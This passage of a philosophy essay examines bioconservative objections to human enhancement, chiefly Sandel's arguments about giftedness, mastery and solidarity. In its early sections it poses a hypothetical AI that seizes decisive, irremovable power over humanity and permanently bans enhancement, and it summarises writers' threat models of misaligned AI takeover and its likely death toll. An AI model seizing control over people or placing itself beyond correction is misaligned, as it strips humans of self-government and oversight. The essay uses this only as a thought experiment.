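# Bioconservative arguments for an unenhanced humanity, and whether an AI custodian that bars enhancement would spare us a harm

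## What bioconservatives oppose, and the case of an AI custodian

Bioconservatism is the view that people should refuse, or tightly limit, the use of biotechnology to raise human capacities, because such use would destroy something valuable in human life as it is. Its defenders include religious and secular writers from both the political left and right. They disagree about what would be lost. Some name a sense of life as given, others dignity, equality, solidarity, authorship of one's own life, or a nature that all human beings share. Most of the books that shaped the debate appeared in the first decade of this century, when the technology they discussed was largely hypothetical.

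Some enhancement is no longer hypothetical, and speculation about artificial intelligence offers an odd test case for the arguments against it. Several writers on AI describe futures in which an AI takes control of the world and keeps humanity alive. Such an AI might treat people well but permanently forbid them to enhance themselves. This ban might spare people a harm if the bioconservatives are right, but it would harm them if the critics of bioconservatism are right.

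### Enhancement and therapy

Bioconservatives oppose enhancement, meaning a biomedical change that raises a capacity above what health requires. Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to therapy, which restores or protects health. Insulin for a diabetic is therapy, while a pill that doubled a healthy student's memory would be enhancement. Some cases are harder to classify.

Whether vaccination counts as enhancement depends on the definition. In *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, the philosophers Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke define enhancement as raising capacities beyond the "normal" level. A vaccine looks like an enhancement on that definition, because a vaccinated child can fight off measles in a way that an unvaccinated child who has never had the virus cannot, so her immune system does more than the normal human one. On the health-based definition it is therapy, because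 the extra resistance only keeps disease away. The health-based definition fits the bioconservatives' target better, since vaccines don't trouble them. But it also treats all disease prevention as therapy, so someone who prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia one after another might live longer than any human ever has without any step counting as enhancement.

A standard example in bioethics has two boys who will both grow up to be about 160 centimetres tall. One is short because a brain tumour has damaged his supply of growth hormone. The other is healthy and has short parents. Growth hormone treatment would give both boys the same extra height and spare them the same teasing, yet it is therapy for the boy with the tumour and enhancement for the healthy one. Leon Kass, one of the leading bioconservatives, admits that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw, because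 normal functioning varies so much: one person is born with perfect pitch and another deaf. Bioliberals, the bioconservatives' main opponents, go further. As Roache and Clarke report, they often argue that anyone who accepts a technology for therapy cannot coherently object to it for enhancement. That seems too quick, because a line can be blurred in places and still separate the clear cases. But the two boys do show that calling a treatment "enhancement" isn't enough to establish that it is wrong, and that some further reason is needed.

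Two other distinctions are independent of this one. The first is between moderate enhancement, which stays within or near the present human range, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. The range is that of the species, so a treatment that took someone from slow to brilliant would be moderate if other people are already that brilliant, while a lifespan of 400 years would be radical for anybody. The second is between somatic changes, which end with the patient, and germline changes, which descendants inherit. Scientists sometimes define these terms more narrowly. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) uses "germline" editing only for laboratory work on embryos, eggs or sperm that nobody plans to use for reproduction, and keeps "heritable" editing as a separate term. Philosophers tend to use "germline" for the change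 that children do inherit, which is the change they argue about.

These distinctions matter because the arguments apply to different kinds of enhancement. An objection to parents choosing a child's genes doesn't apply to an adult who takes a memory pill, and a fear that humanity will split into two species has little bearing on a gain of five IQ points.

### The camps

Five bioconservatives come up often. Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, wrote *Our Posthuman Future*. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made from them, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents designing their children's genes. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, wrote *The Case against Perfection*. George Annas, a health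 lawyer, has called for an international treaty against altering the human species.

Bioliberals, by contrast, hold that enhancement should generally be left to individual choice, whether or not they think it is a good idea. Transhumanists think it is, and they especially welcome radical enhancement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, expects it to amplify intelligence and even add to the range of emotions people can feel.

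Roache and Clarke classify critics of enhancement by their objections. A bioconservative, in their sense, believes that enhancement is intrinsically wrong and that governments should therefore ban or severely restrict it. Someone who worries only about the consequences of particular enhancements (such as an unsafe drug, or one that only the rich can buy) is a "biomoderate". Giubilini, in *Challenging human enhancement*, likewise treats conservatives as one subset of the people who would restrict enhancement.

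If the drug were safe and cheap, the biomoderate would have no objection left, but the bioconservative would still object. "Intrinsically wrong" is a slightly too narrow description of that objection, though. Habermas argues that a child whose parents chose her genes may no longer be able to see herself as the sole author of her life, which is an effect that in principle might not occur. He is still a bioconservative in the wider sense, because he fears losing a part of human life as it now is that no safety trial or subsidy would restore.

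Roache and Clarke also think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants a ban. People in most Western societies expect the state to have compelling reasons, usually a risk of significant harm to others, before it stops a mentally sound adult from doing something. Roache and Clarke complain that bioconservatives rarely give such reasons and rely on intuition instead; Kass himself writes that it is difficult to put his disquiet into words. The complaint is fair, but a reader can often reconstruct a half-stated argument from what its author did write, and only then is it clear which premise is weak.

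### What is possible now

Almost nothing on sale today counts as enhancement, though some of it comes close. Parents who go through IVF in the United States can pay to have their embryos ranked by predicted height or intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes one seller, Nucleus Genomics, and a patient who spent about $10,000 there. The ranking uses polygenic scores, which combine the effects of many genetic variants. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus claimed in September 2026 that, using its newest model, it found a gap of about 14 IQ points between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten. Measured against an average embryo, which is the more useful comparison, the gain Nucleus claims is about 7 points, or about 5 in a batch of five. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain from five embryos at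 about 2.5 points. An advertising watchdog found that Nucleus's evidence did not establish that it could pick out the highest-IQ embryo in a group (Nucleus said it would appeal), and in December 2025 committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use such screening. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, describes a divide among scientists on the subject. Even if the screening works, it isn't enhancement, because it changes which child the parents have without altering anyone's DNA or giving any child a capacity she would otherwise have lacked.

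Editing an embryo would be a true germline change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for it. Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026) reports on two teams that tried base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA, in human embryos. It was less likely than older methods to damage chromosomes, but both teams still saw edits that took hold in only some of an embryo's cells, and unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. One team altered a gene that regulates cholesterol. That edit falls in the same grey area as vaccination, because it would lower the risk of heart disease for a child who isn't ill. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that at least two American companies, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working towards making babies from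 edited embryos, though this is illegal in the United States. Origin's chief executive says she wants only to prevent inherited disease, but Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering in Berkeley with an open interest in engineering smarter and stronger children.

Professional bodies have responded with calls for delay. In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses that other therapies could not serve, and the absence of ethical consensus, according to the announcement from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025). They repeated the call that November, after news of the commercial efforts, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). In October 2026 the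 bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal *JAMA* for standards backed by credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). Most of this reasoning is biomoderate, since new evidence could answer it and a ten-year moratorium comes up for review.

### The custodian

An AI custodian's ban would never come up for review. In the case at issue, an AI holds decisive power over humanity, so no government or coalition can overrule or remove it. It uses that power kindly. People are safe and well fed, choose their own work, friends and beliefs, and get every therapy medicine can offer. The custodian forbids only biological enhancement, but it bans every form permanently and for everyone, whether moderate or radical, somatic or germline.

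The case doesn't specify the custodian's motive. The custodian might value human beings as they are, much as a conservationist values a species, or it might not want rivals. The case stipulates that people are treated well because the misery of hunger or fear would overwhelm any effect of the ban. Bioconservatives usually want humanity to stay unenhanced and want human beings to choose this through their own laws. The custodian delivers only the first, and people live under domination, meaning that a power can interfere with their choices at will, whether or not it does.

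People disagree about whether an AI with so much power would leave anyone alive. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development goes on as it has, a likely outcome is that humanity has no power but lives well. A superintelligent AI could keep people alive and comfortable with a tiny share of its resources, so even a slight regard for their welfare would be enough. Unlike the custodian case, Nesov's future contains no ban on enhancement. People could change themselves as they liked, but a shortage of matter to compute with would keep them from ever catching up with the AIs in charge. Nesov allows that in the distant future humanity may include no biological humans.

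Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on a similar idea in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs (roughly, AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions) seize power, he guesses that about half of all living people die in expectation and that extinction is about 25 per cent likely. He reckons that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, losing them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that the AIs would have some small motive to accept that loss and that it would be enough. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, so the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

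Greenblatt counts it as a death if an AI rewires a person into someone extremely different without her informed consent, but he does not count it as extinction if humanity turns itself into "very inhuman beings" with informed consent. Most bioconservatives would agree with him about the rewired person, though many would say that a humanity that chose to become something else had ended too.

The doubters think an AI is unlikely to have the slight regard for humans on which all this depends. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that cars did away with more than 80 per cent of horses, and that the rest survive because people like them. Humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, so they would survive only if it liked them, and Yudkowsky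 and Soares don't expect a race to superintelligence to produce an AI that cares about people even a little. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. None of these writers predicts a permanent ban on enhancement, but the custodian case doesn't have to be probable to test the bioconservative arguments.

### Harm and its baselines

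Whether the ban would harm people depends on what it is compared with. On the comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been on some baseline, a stated alternative. Write *W*(*x*) for how well people's lives go in situation *x*. The harm that the ban does, measured against a baseline *b*, is then

*W*(*b*) − *W*(ban).

The ban has made people worse off if the result is positive and has spared them a harm if it is negative. For a fair comparison, *W* must allow for goods such as dignity or authorship of one's life. A measure that counted only health and pleasure would decide the question against the bioconservatives in advance.

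Three baselines suggest themselves: the same custodian without the ban, a humanity that decides for itself, and extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lives go at 70 under the ban, at 75 under the same custodian without it, at 80 in a self-governing humanity, and at 0 if everyone is dead. Measured against extinction, the ban looks like a gift of 70 points. But people owe all 70 to being alive and well treated, and by that standard almost any restriction on a life worth living would come out harmless. Measured against self-government, the ban looks like a loss of 10 points. That figure runs two things together:

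*W*(self-rule) − *W*(ban) = [*W*(self-rule) − *W*(no ban)] + [*W*(no ban) − *W*(ban)].

The first bracket is the harm of living under a custodian at all, and only the second is the effect of the ban. Here each is 5. Suppose instead that bioconservatives are right about what enhancement does, and that lives under the custodian without the ban would rate 60. People under the ban are still 10 points worse off than under self-government, but the sum is now 20 for the custodian's rule and minus 10 for the ban. The ban spares them a harm even though the custodian, taken as a whole, does them one. We can see this only by comparing their lives with lives under the same custodian without the ban, because that changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. A self-governing humanity would differ in many other ways, and it might well pass restrictions of its own.

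The assumption that lifting the ban would leave everything else unchanged could be false. If the custodian keeps people alive only because they can never become its rivals, the realistic alternative to the ban is extinction. People might then be wise to accept the ban to survive, but that would not be evidence that enhancement is bad for them.

A permanent ban also affects who comes to exist, because over a few generations different people would meet and have different children. A woman born 200 years into the ban could not say she would have been better off without it, since without it she would probably never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. We can compare how each person alive when the ban begins would fare with and without it, but for later generations we have to compare the lives people lead under the ban with the lives other people would have led without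 it.

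## Giftedness and the objection to mastery

Anyone who thinks that enhancement would harm people has to say what those people would lose. Michael Sandel argues in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004) that we would lose the sense that our talents and our children come to us as gifts. He wrote the essay for *The Atlantic Monthly* and expanded it into a 2007 book of the same name.

Sandel first sets aside the usual objections to enhancement. He supposes that it is safe and asks what would still trouble us about it. He doesn't think the answer is unfairness. An athlete with engineered muscles would have an advantage over his rivals, but some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody calls sport unfair for that reason. If only the rich could afford to make their children taller, the state could subsidise the treatment for everyone else. He also rejects the idea that parents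 who choose a child's genes take away her freedom, because if they didn't choose, her genes would be left to chance and she still wouldn't have chosen them. (Habermas defends a subtler version of this worry.) Finally, concern for children can't explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

Sandel considers a fertility clinic in Virginia that sorted sperm so that couples could choose the sex of their next child. Because the sorting took place before conception, it destroyed no embryos. The clinic accepted only couples who already had more children of one sex and wanted to balance their family, and most of them chose girls. The usual complaints about sex selection therefore don't apply, but Sandel still objects. Sperm sorting, like embryo screening, isn't enhancement, so his objection is a broader one to choosing what people used to accept as given.

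### Too much agency

A common complaint about steroids is that they take the achievement away from the athlete: the more the drug contributes, the more our admiration shifts to his pharmacist. Sandel sees a good deal in this, but he thinks the deeper danger is an excess of agency rather than a lack of it. He calls it "hyperagency", an ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes and satisfy our desires. He doesn't set out his argument in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

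1. Nobody's talents are wholly her own doing.
2. Recognising this sustains certain virtues, humility above all.
3. Enhancement expresses an attitude of mastery that denies it, and spreads that attitude.
4. So enhancement erodes those virtues.

Sandel thinks parenthood teaches humility better than any other relationship. We choose our friends and spouses partly for qualities we like, but parents have to love a child whose qualities they could neither choose nor predict. He says this teaches them an "openness to the unbidden", the theologian William F. May's phrase for a readiness to welcome what we did not ask for. A couple who chose to have a tall, musical daughter might love her dearly and never bully her into playing the cello, but Sandel would still object that they had missed this lesson. Michael Hauskeller, who defends Sandel in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* (2011),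 points out the odd consequence that enhancement always harms the people who do the enhancing, even if it does the child no harm.

Sandel's other main case is sport. Pete Rose was a baseball player of modest gifts who excelled through grit, while Joe DiMaggio played with a natural grace that seemed effortless. Suppose we learned that both had taken drugs. Sandel thinks sport is about excellence, which consists partly in displaying gifts the athlete did nothing to earn, whereas someone who thinks sport is about effort will say the drugs were a shortcut. In support of Sandel's view, nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trained harder than Michael Jordan would deserve more acclaim. Enhancement, on this view, is a high-tech form of striving that corrupts the display of natural talent.

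This seems right about sport, or at least about the part of it that involves admiring what some bodies can do, but it is less clear that it applies to the rest of life. Patients go to a surgeon to be treated, not to admire the natural steadiness of her hands, and the operation would be no worse if a drug made her hands steadier. Similarly, people often want a better memory or longer concentration for what it would help them do.

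### Giftedness as a fact and as an attitude

Sandel uses "giftedness" for both a fact and an attitude, either of which can exist without the other. The fact is that people's talents are not wholly their own doing. The attitude is one possible response to that fact, and it combines gratitude, humility and a willingness to leave some things alone.

Imagine two violinists in a world where gene therapy can give people perfect pitch. Anna was born with perfect pitch and quick fingers, but she credits her success entirely to practice and thinks weaker players are lazy. Ben had a poor ear until he was thirty, when he chose and paid for the therapy. He often thinks of the researchers who developed it and of the luck that let him afford it, and he gives free lessons to children from poor families. Ben has the humility that Sandel values and Anna lacks it, even though she is the one who was born with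 her gift.

Nobody's talents are wholly her own doing, as Sandel says, and enhancement could not easily change that. If it damages anything, it damages our attitude toward that fact. Ben chose his ear, but he didn't choose the love of music that made him want it, and Hauskeller observes that a person always needs some talents to give herself others. A child whose parents picked her genes has done no more to earn her talents than one whose genes were left to chance.

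That turns Sandel's conclusion into a prediction about psychology. Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, in *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), call the predicted effect contingent and speculative. They imagine a user of enhancements who knows that she would be nothing without the contributions of nature, God or fortune. Her example shows that Sandel needs a reason to think enhancement would make people more like Anna, though one imaginary user isn't evidence of how most users would turn out.

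### Gifts without a giver

Some critics don't think this attitude is worth having. Hauskeller reports that the philosopher John Harris denies that humility is a virtue, and that the transhumanist Max More thinks religion has stifled people's sense of their own worth by teaching them to abase themselves before higher powers. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan objects that a gift requires a giver, and nature can't be one, so talk of gifts makes no sense outside religion.

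According to a review of his book in Commonweal, Sandel replies that even convinced secularists talk sensibly about an athlete's or a musician's gifts. Hauskeller adds that people often feel grateful for their health or their children without thinking that anybody gave them these things. He also holds that we could not feel grateful to each other unless we first had this more general gratitude. He offers no evidence for that claim, but he doesn't need it to answer Caplan, because many atheists are thankful to be alive and know that they did nothing to deserve it.

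Leon Kass, who is on Sandel's side, raises a harder objection. He points out that nature also gives us smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease, so we can't decide whether to keep something just by knowing that it is given. Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), a philosophy blog, asks whether someone whose congenital defect makes her life a misery must appreciate the defect. Hauskeller answers by separating the given from the gifted. Anything can be given, but a gift, such as a healthy body, has to be good for the person who gets it, which rules out smallpox. She has not earned the gift and could not have demanded it, and it is hers to keep, though she owes it some care.

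The distinction explains why smallpox isn't a gift, but it also allows a good deal of enhancement. A healthy person can have tone-deafness, a bad temper or a poor sense of direction, so removing these traits would be enhancement rather than treatment. They do her no good, so they aren't gifts on Hauskeller's test, and gratitude gives her no reason to keep them.

Being grateful for something also doesn't in itself give you a reason not to change it. If a friend knits you a jumper and you swap it for a better one, you insult your friend. But you can win a car in a raffle and swap it for a van without insulting anybody, however grateful you are for your undeserved luck. Such luck is reason enough to be humble, but a duty to keep what you got seems to depend on somebody having given it to you.

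Guy Kahane, in *Mastery Without Mystery* (2011), distinguishes what is unbidden for a particular person from what is absolutely unbidden, meaning that no agent brought it about. A speaker's last-minute cancellation is unbidden for the organisers, but not absolutely unbidden, because the speaker chose it. If God exists, nothing is absolutely unbidden, because there is always an agent behind it. The Moravian Church, a Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether couples should marry. Its members believed that the lots expressed God's good will, which made it reasonable for them to accept the result. If there is no God, a couple who leave their child's traits to chance are leaving them to a process with no purpose. Kahane concludes that a non-believer has a standing reason to choose well where she can, and that leaving a thing to chance suggests it doesn't much matter to her.

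Kahane goes too far when he calls gratitude to a purposeless universe a kind of idolatry, since such gratitude may do a person good even if nobody receives it. But Sandel does seem to need more than gratitude. As Kahane notes, Sandel himself writes that we may have to choose between dropping our unease about enhancement and finding some way to "re-enchant" nature. That is hard to reconcile with Sandel's claim that his argument works without religion.

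Hauskeller defends seeing life as a gift without assuming a giver, on the grounds that people who see it this way live better. Bostrom described a posthuman who, at 170, listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. Hauskeller finds this depressing. If Mozart is good only until something better comes along, he argues, the same will be true of whatever posthumans listen to, and they will be no more satisfied than we are. He thinks someone who looks at the world like this can never feel at home in it. This is a good argument for contentment, and some transhumanists may think this way. But a person can love Mozart and still hope to hear something new, so the argument doesn't show that wanting to improve things must stop us loving what we have.

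### Wanting mastery and wanting a good

Sandel claims that enhancement expresses a drive to mastery. In *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), Frances Kamm asks whether a desire for mastery motivates people who enhance, and whether it would make enhancement wrong if it did. Faik Kurtulmuş sets out her argument step by step in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection* (2018).

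Most people who want mastery want it as a means. A mother who would like her daughter to have an excellent memory may want it so that the girl can enjoy learning languages. The mother values the girl's enjoyment, which lies outside her own will, so Sandel can't say that enhancement has left her with nothing else to affirm. Other people may want mastery for its own sake but want other things too, and they can still be delighted by good fortune they did nothing to bring about. Suppose a scientist cares about nothing but mastery over nature and works on a cure for congenital blindness purely to get it. We may not admire him, but it would be absurd to say he is acting wrongly by looking for the cure.

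Kahane reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing mastery from wilfulness. Parents who try to give a child talents that will help her flourish are guided by what is good for her, a standard they did not invent. He suggests that parents who wanted to impose their arbitrary will would pick her traits at random, as already happens in the genetic lottery.

Sandel replied to Kamm in his 2007 book. According to Kurtulmuş, Sandel denies that everyone who enhances is seeking mastery, and he also denies that seeking it is so wrong that good consequences could never make up for it. He is concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being". Hauskeller explains that an action can express and strengthen the drive to mastery even if that drive is nobody's motive. If everyone drives to work just to get there on time, they may together make a city in which nobody wants to walk. In the same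 way, parents who each want a modest good for one child might together produce a culture that treats every human trait as something to improve.

This answers Kamm's example of the scientist, but it weakens Sandel's objection. Hauskeller says that Sandel is calling enhancement unwise rather than immoral, and that losing their sense of giftedness would impoverish people without making them wicked. If so, the loss is one thing to weigh against others. Sandel resists this too, because he thinks that weighing harms against benefits can't capture his concern. Kurtulmuş answers that it can, provided that we count unconditional love and humility among the benefits. Hauskeller concedes that even if humility is a good, it might be worth giving up some of it for other goods. Sandel's argument would then not settle whether a woman should double her working memory if doing so made her slightly less humble.

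Sandel also replies that we disempower ourselves when we change our nature to fit the world, because we should be changing the world to fit us. In 2004 he had made a similar point about stimulants such as Ritalin, which he saw as a way of complying with a competitive society's demands. This has some force, because a student who takes pills to survive an unreasonable workload might do better to protest about the workload. But the complaint is about pressure, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants a better memory because she loves history. Kurtulmuş finds a different merit in the reply. He thinks that a person who was open to any change in herself would scarcely be a person, and that some enhancements would make people lose their identity. However, that is a reason to refuse only those enhancements.

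### Medicine and ambitious parents

If it is wrong to remake what we are given, medicine seems wrong too. Eradicating smallpox, for example, was a clear exercise of mastery over nature. Sandel answers that healing honours nature because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish instead of overriding them. Pomona College's *Sandel against enhancement*, a set of notes for students, argues that his reasons against enhancement would, if sound, also be reasons against treatment.

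That reading of Sandel is too quick, since he does distinguish healing from enhancement. But the distinction doesn't come from giftedness. A child with a weak heart came to her parents that way, and surgeons who repair it do not accept her as she came. To say that they are restoring her nature, we first have to know that a strong heart belongs to it and a weak one does not, and we get that from the idea of health. Sandel can use that idea, as bioconservatives generally do, but he then has to explain why a drive to mastery that is harmless in a heart surgeon becomes corrupting when the same surgeon makes a healthy heart stronger.

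Defenders of enhancement say that if parents may pay for tennis camp and exam coaching, they may pay for better genes. Sandel agrees that the two are similar in spirit, but concludes that something is wrong with the coaching. He calls it "hyperparenting", an anxious excess of control. He doesn't want parents to do nothing, though. May had distinguished accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks her good. Parents who offer only accepting love slide into neglect, and those who offer only transforming love badger the child and finally reject her.

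This is an attractive picture of parenthood, but it makes the objection a matter of proportion. Parents who give their daughter piano lessons and also love her when she plays badly have the balance right. It is hard to see why they could not keep that balance while giving her a safe pill that helped her practise, particularly if it was her only enhancement. McPherson (2024), who defends a related view, describes a proper relationship between a "choosing-controlling" stance and an "accepting-appreciating" one, with humility restraining the urge to control. Such a view seems to condemn a life devoted to enhancement more clearly than it condemns any single enhancement. Critics have accused Sandel of rejecting enhancement altogether, and Brian Penrose, in *Sandel on enhancement* (2016), defends him against one of them, Anton van Niekerk.

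### How much chance would remain

Sandel most fears a world in which parents have nearly complete control over their children's traits. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that such a world is possible. According to Hauskeller, Buchanan argues that even the most extreme enhancements would leave plenty that people could not control, so they would be in no danger of a "giftedness shortage". For example, two people with identical genes can still have different teachers, illnesses and luck in relationships.

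Kahane makes the same argument about reproduction. Genes interact with each other and with an unpredictable environment, so the results of choosing them will always be uncertain. A couple who go through IVF to improve their odds will probably end up more aware of what they can't control, because IVF is unpleasant and often fails. Reproduction also already involves some choice, since people choose whom to have children with and when. If chance in reproduction were so valuable, Kahane says, we could have more of it by assigning spouses by lottery or by making everyone use contraceptives that fail at random, but nobody wants this. Sandel could answer that he wants to keep some chance in parenthood, not to have as much as possible, but he would then have to say how much is enough.

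Hauskeller makes two replies to Buchanan. The first is that many supporters of enhancement want complete control, and that one of the main reasons for enhancement disappears if they can't have it. This is unconvincing, because a person can want a better memory without having control over everything. His second reply is much stronger. He argues that what matters is whether people will still notice how much they owe to chance. An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains the worry in the same way. Enhancement might lead us to believe that we are hyperagents even if we are nowhere near it. For example, a couple who had chosen two or three of their son's traits might come to think of the whole boy as their work.

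Genetic enhancement might make parents less humble, but so far this is a guess. The Pomona College notes propose testing it by looking at things people already do to improve themselves. We could compare parents who get braces for their children's teeth with otherwise similar parents who don't, and see whether the first group is any less humble. Sandel offers no such comparison. Braces may also be too trivial to tell us much about genes, so even a clear result would not settle the matter.

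Sandel's prediction about responsibility is better supported. Today a coach can blame a player who misses a rebound for standing in the wrong place. If players could choose their height, Sandel says, the coach could blame him for being too short. Parents would likewise have to answer for the traits they chose, or failed to choose, for their children. Sandel reports that players on some professional teams already criticise teammates for "playing naked" when they take the field without stimulants.

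This part of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to mastery. Once a treatment exists, declining it is a choice, and other people can hold that choice against you however humble you are. The argument also doesn't require complete control, because the coach can blame a short player as soon as height can be chosen, even if nothing else can. Kahane accepts that the burden on parents is a real worry. He only points out that it is hard to reconcile with the charge that parents would lose touch with everything outside their own will, since a heavy responsibility is one of the things that most reliably reminds people of that outside world.

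More responsibility isn't always a loss. When there was no vaccine, a child's death from measles was bad luck. Now her parents may have to answer for it, but the vaccine does so much for the child that the extra responsibility is worth bearing, and few people would give up the vaccine to spare parents that. Extra height in basketball is different. If every player grew by ten centimetres, all of them could be blamed for not having grown by twenty, and none would be more likely to get a rebound.

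## Solidarity and the knowledge that talent is luck

Sandel thinks that if people had to answer for their genes, they would also lose solidarity, which here means a willingness to share your good fortune with people who have less, because you did nothing to earn it. A surgeon shows solidarity in this sense if she pays high taxes gladly because she knows she was lucky to be born clever, but not if she pays them only because she fears prison.

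Sandel argues that successful people owe their talents to the genetic lottery, so they are wrong to feel entitled to everything those talents earn in a market. They should share it with people who, through no fault of their own, have fewer talents. He also claims that people share more readily when they remember how much of their success was luck. He thinks enhancement would make this harder to remember, and successful people would come to see themselves as self-made.

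### The insurance pool

Sandel's model for this is insurance. Suppose ten people know that one of them will fall ill and face a bill of 10,000, but nobody knows which one. If each pays 1,000 into a pool, the pool covers the bill. Most people would rather lose 1,000 for certain than run a one-in-ten risk of losing 10,000, so all ten have a selfish reason to join. Nine of them end up paying for someone else's treatment without having to care about that person.

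Now suppose nine of them learn from a perfect genetic test that they will stay healthy. Insurance is then worth nothing to them, so if they are purely self-interested they leave, and the tenth person pays the whole 10,000. A less accurate test would also raise the cost for those who remain, but by less. When *n* people share the risk equally, each pays 10,000/*n*, so a test that identified only five of the ten as staying healthy would leave the other five paying 2,000 each.

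A law making membership compulsory would hold the pool together. Sandel mentions that the US Senate had recently voted to stop health insurers from discriminating on genetic grounds, but that wouldn't be enough here, because the nine could still learn their own results and leave. All ten would have a selfish reason to vote for compulsory membership before the test, but only one would afterwards.

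Sandel thinks that control over genes could weaken solidarity in society, as knowledge of genes would in an insurance pool, though he admits that this is more speculative. Today, a man who struggles at school and ends up poor has had bad luck. If his parents could have given him a better memory, other people might see him as someone whose parents failed to act. Sandel predicts that they would regard people like him as "unfit" rather than disadvantaged, and would want to repair them instead of compensating them.

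The analogy is weaker than it looks because the pool depends on ignorance and self-interest, whereas solidarity is supposed to survive the knowledge of who is lucky. After the test, the nine healthy people know exactly how lucky they are and that they did nothing to deserve it. On Sandel's own account, this knowledge ought to make them share. Staying and paying their 1,000 anyway would show solidarity, and any who leave never had much of it. Nor does the pool collapse because of control, since none of the ten chose their genes. The example does show that once people know their risks, the unlucky have to rely on other people's goodwill, so any loss of goodwill would hurt them more.

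### Whose fault and whose luck

In a 2007 post on the blog Crooked Timber about Sandel's book, the philosopher Harry Brighouse states the psychological claim more carefully. He expects the change to be in how we see other people rather than in how we see our own talents, because we would start to think of their lack of talent as somebody's responsibility. As an example, he says that having a child with Down's syndrome is now usually a choice in most rich countries where abortion is legal, even if the parents' only choice was to decline a test.

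But the parents made that choice, not the child. If a girl is hurt in a car crash because her father forgot to fasten her seat belt, people blame the father and still expect the hospital to treat her. His carelessness was bad luck for her, just as having parents who picked excellent genes is good luck for a child. People who reasoned consistently would therefore have as much reason to share in a world of chosen genes as they have now. Sandel has to predict that they will be inconsistent and hold the parents' choice against the child. A taxpayer could easily do this by saying that parents who refused a cheap treatment should bear the cost themselves, which would leave the child without help. An adult who refuses an enhancement for himself is in a weaker position, because the choice was his own.

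The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that solidarity would fall. He writes in Marginal Revolution's *What's wrong with perfection* that anyone who wants to arouse sympathy should hold up a picture of a young child with birth defects. This doesn't settle much, because most people who see such a picture assume that nobody could have prevented the defects, and Sandel is worried about a world in which they would assume that somebody could have. Cowen's other question is harder to answer. He asks how much contingency is good for us, and whether we would have more solidarity if our lives also depended on escaping malaria and tuberculosis. The philosopher Tom Hurka, commenting on Brighouse's post, asks the same about broken bones. Nobody would recommend that doctors stop setting them, even though we might all feel more subject to luck if everyone who broke a leg limped for life.

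Brighouse, who shares much of Sandel's unease, agrees that solidarity is not always worth preserving. He imagines a way to raise the intelligence of people in the lower part of the range without raising anyone else's. This might weaken solidarity somewhat, but he thinks the benefit to the worse off would justify it. In the insurance pool, whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the benefit. With the pool intact, the person who falls ill pays 1,000. If a treatment cut her bill from 10,000 to 500, she would be better off than before even if the other nine stopped contributing. If it cut the bill only to 3,000 and they stopped contributing, she would be worse off. Someone who valued solidarity for its own sake would want a bigger gain before giving it up, but would hardly want to keep people ill so that others could help them.

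Enhancement could also make people more generous. Cowen predicts that parents would choose caring children, partly because such children would be more obedient and would attract better partners. Employers might test a job applicant's hair to see how cooperative she was. Cowen acknowledges that he is speculating, and his prediction doesn't fully answer Sandel's worry, since a cooperative colleague may still vote against paying strangers' medical bills. Hurka recalls a more direct example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a genetic change that makes people more compassionate. If that worked, it would increase solidarity, and Sandel could not object to it on those grounds.

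### Experiments on luck and merit

Economists have tested whether people share money more equally when they know it came from luck. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden hired 1,334 people online to do small tasks and paired them. In each pair, one worker was due 6 dollars and the other nothing. Two thousand onlookers, half from the United States and half from Norway, each decided whether to move any of the money within one pair, and the workers received what the onlooker decided. Some onlookers learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the money had gone to the worker who did better at a code-recognition task.

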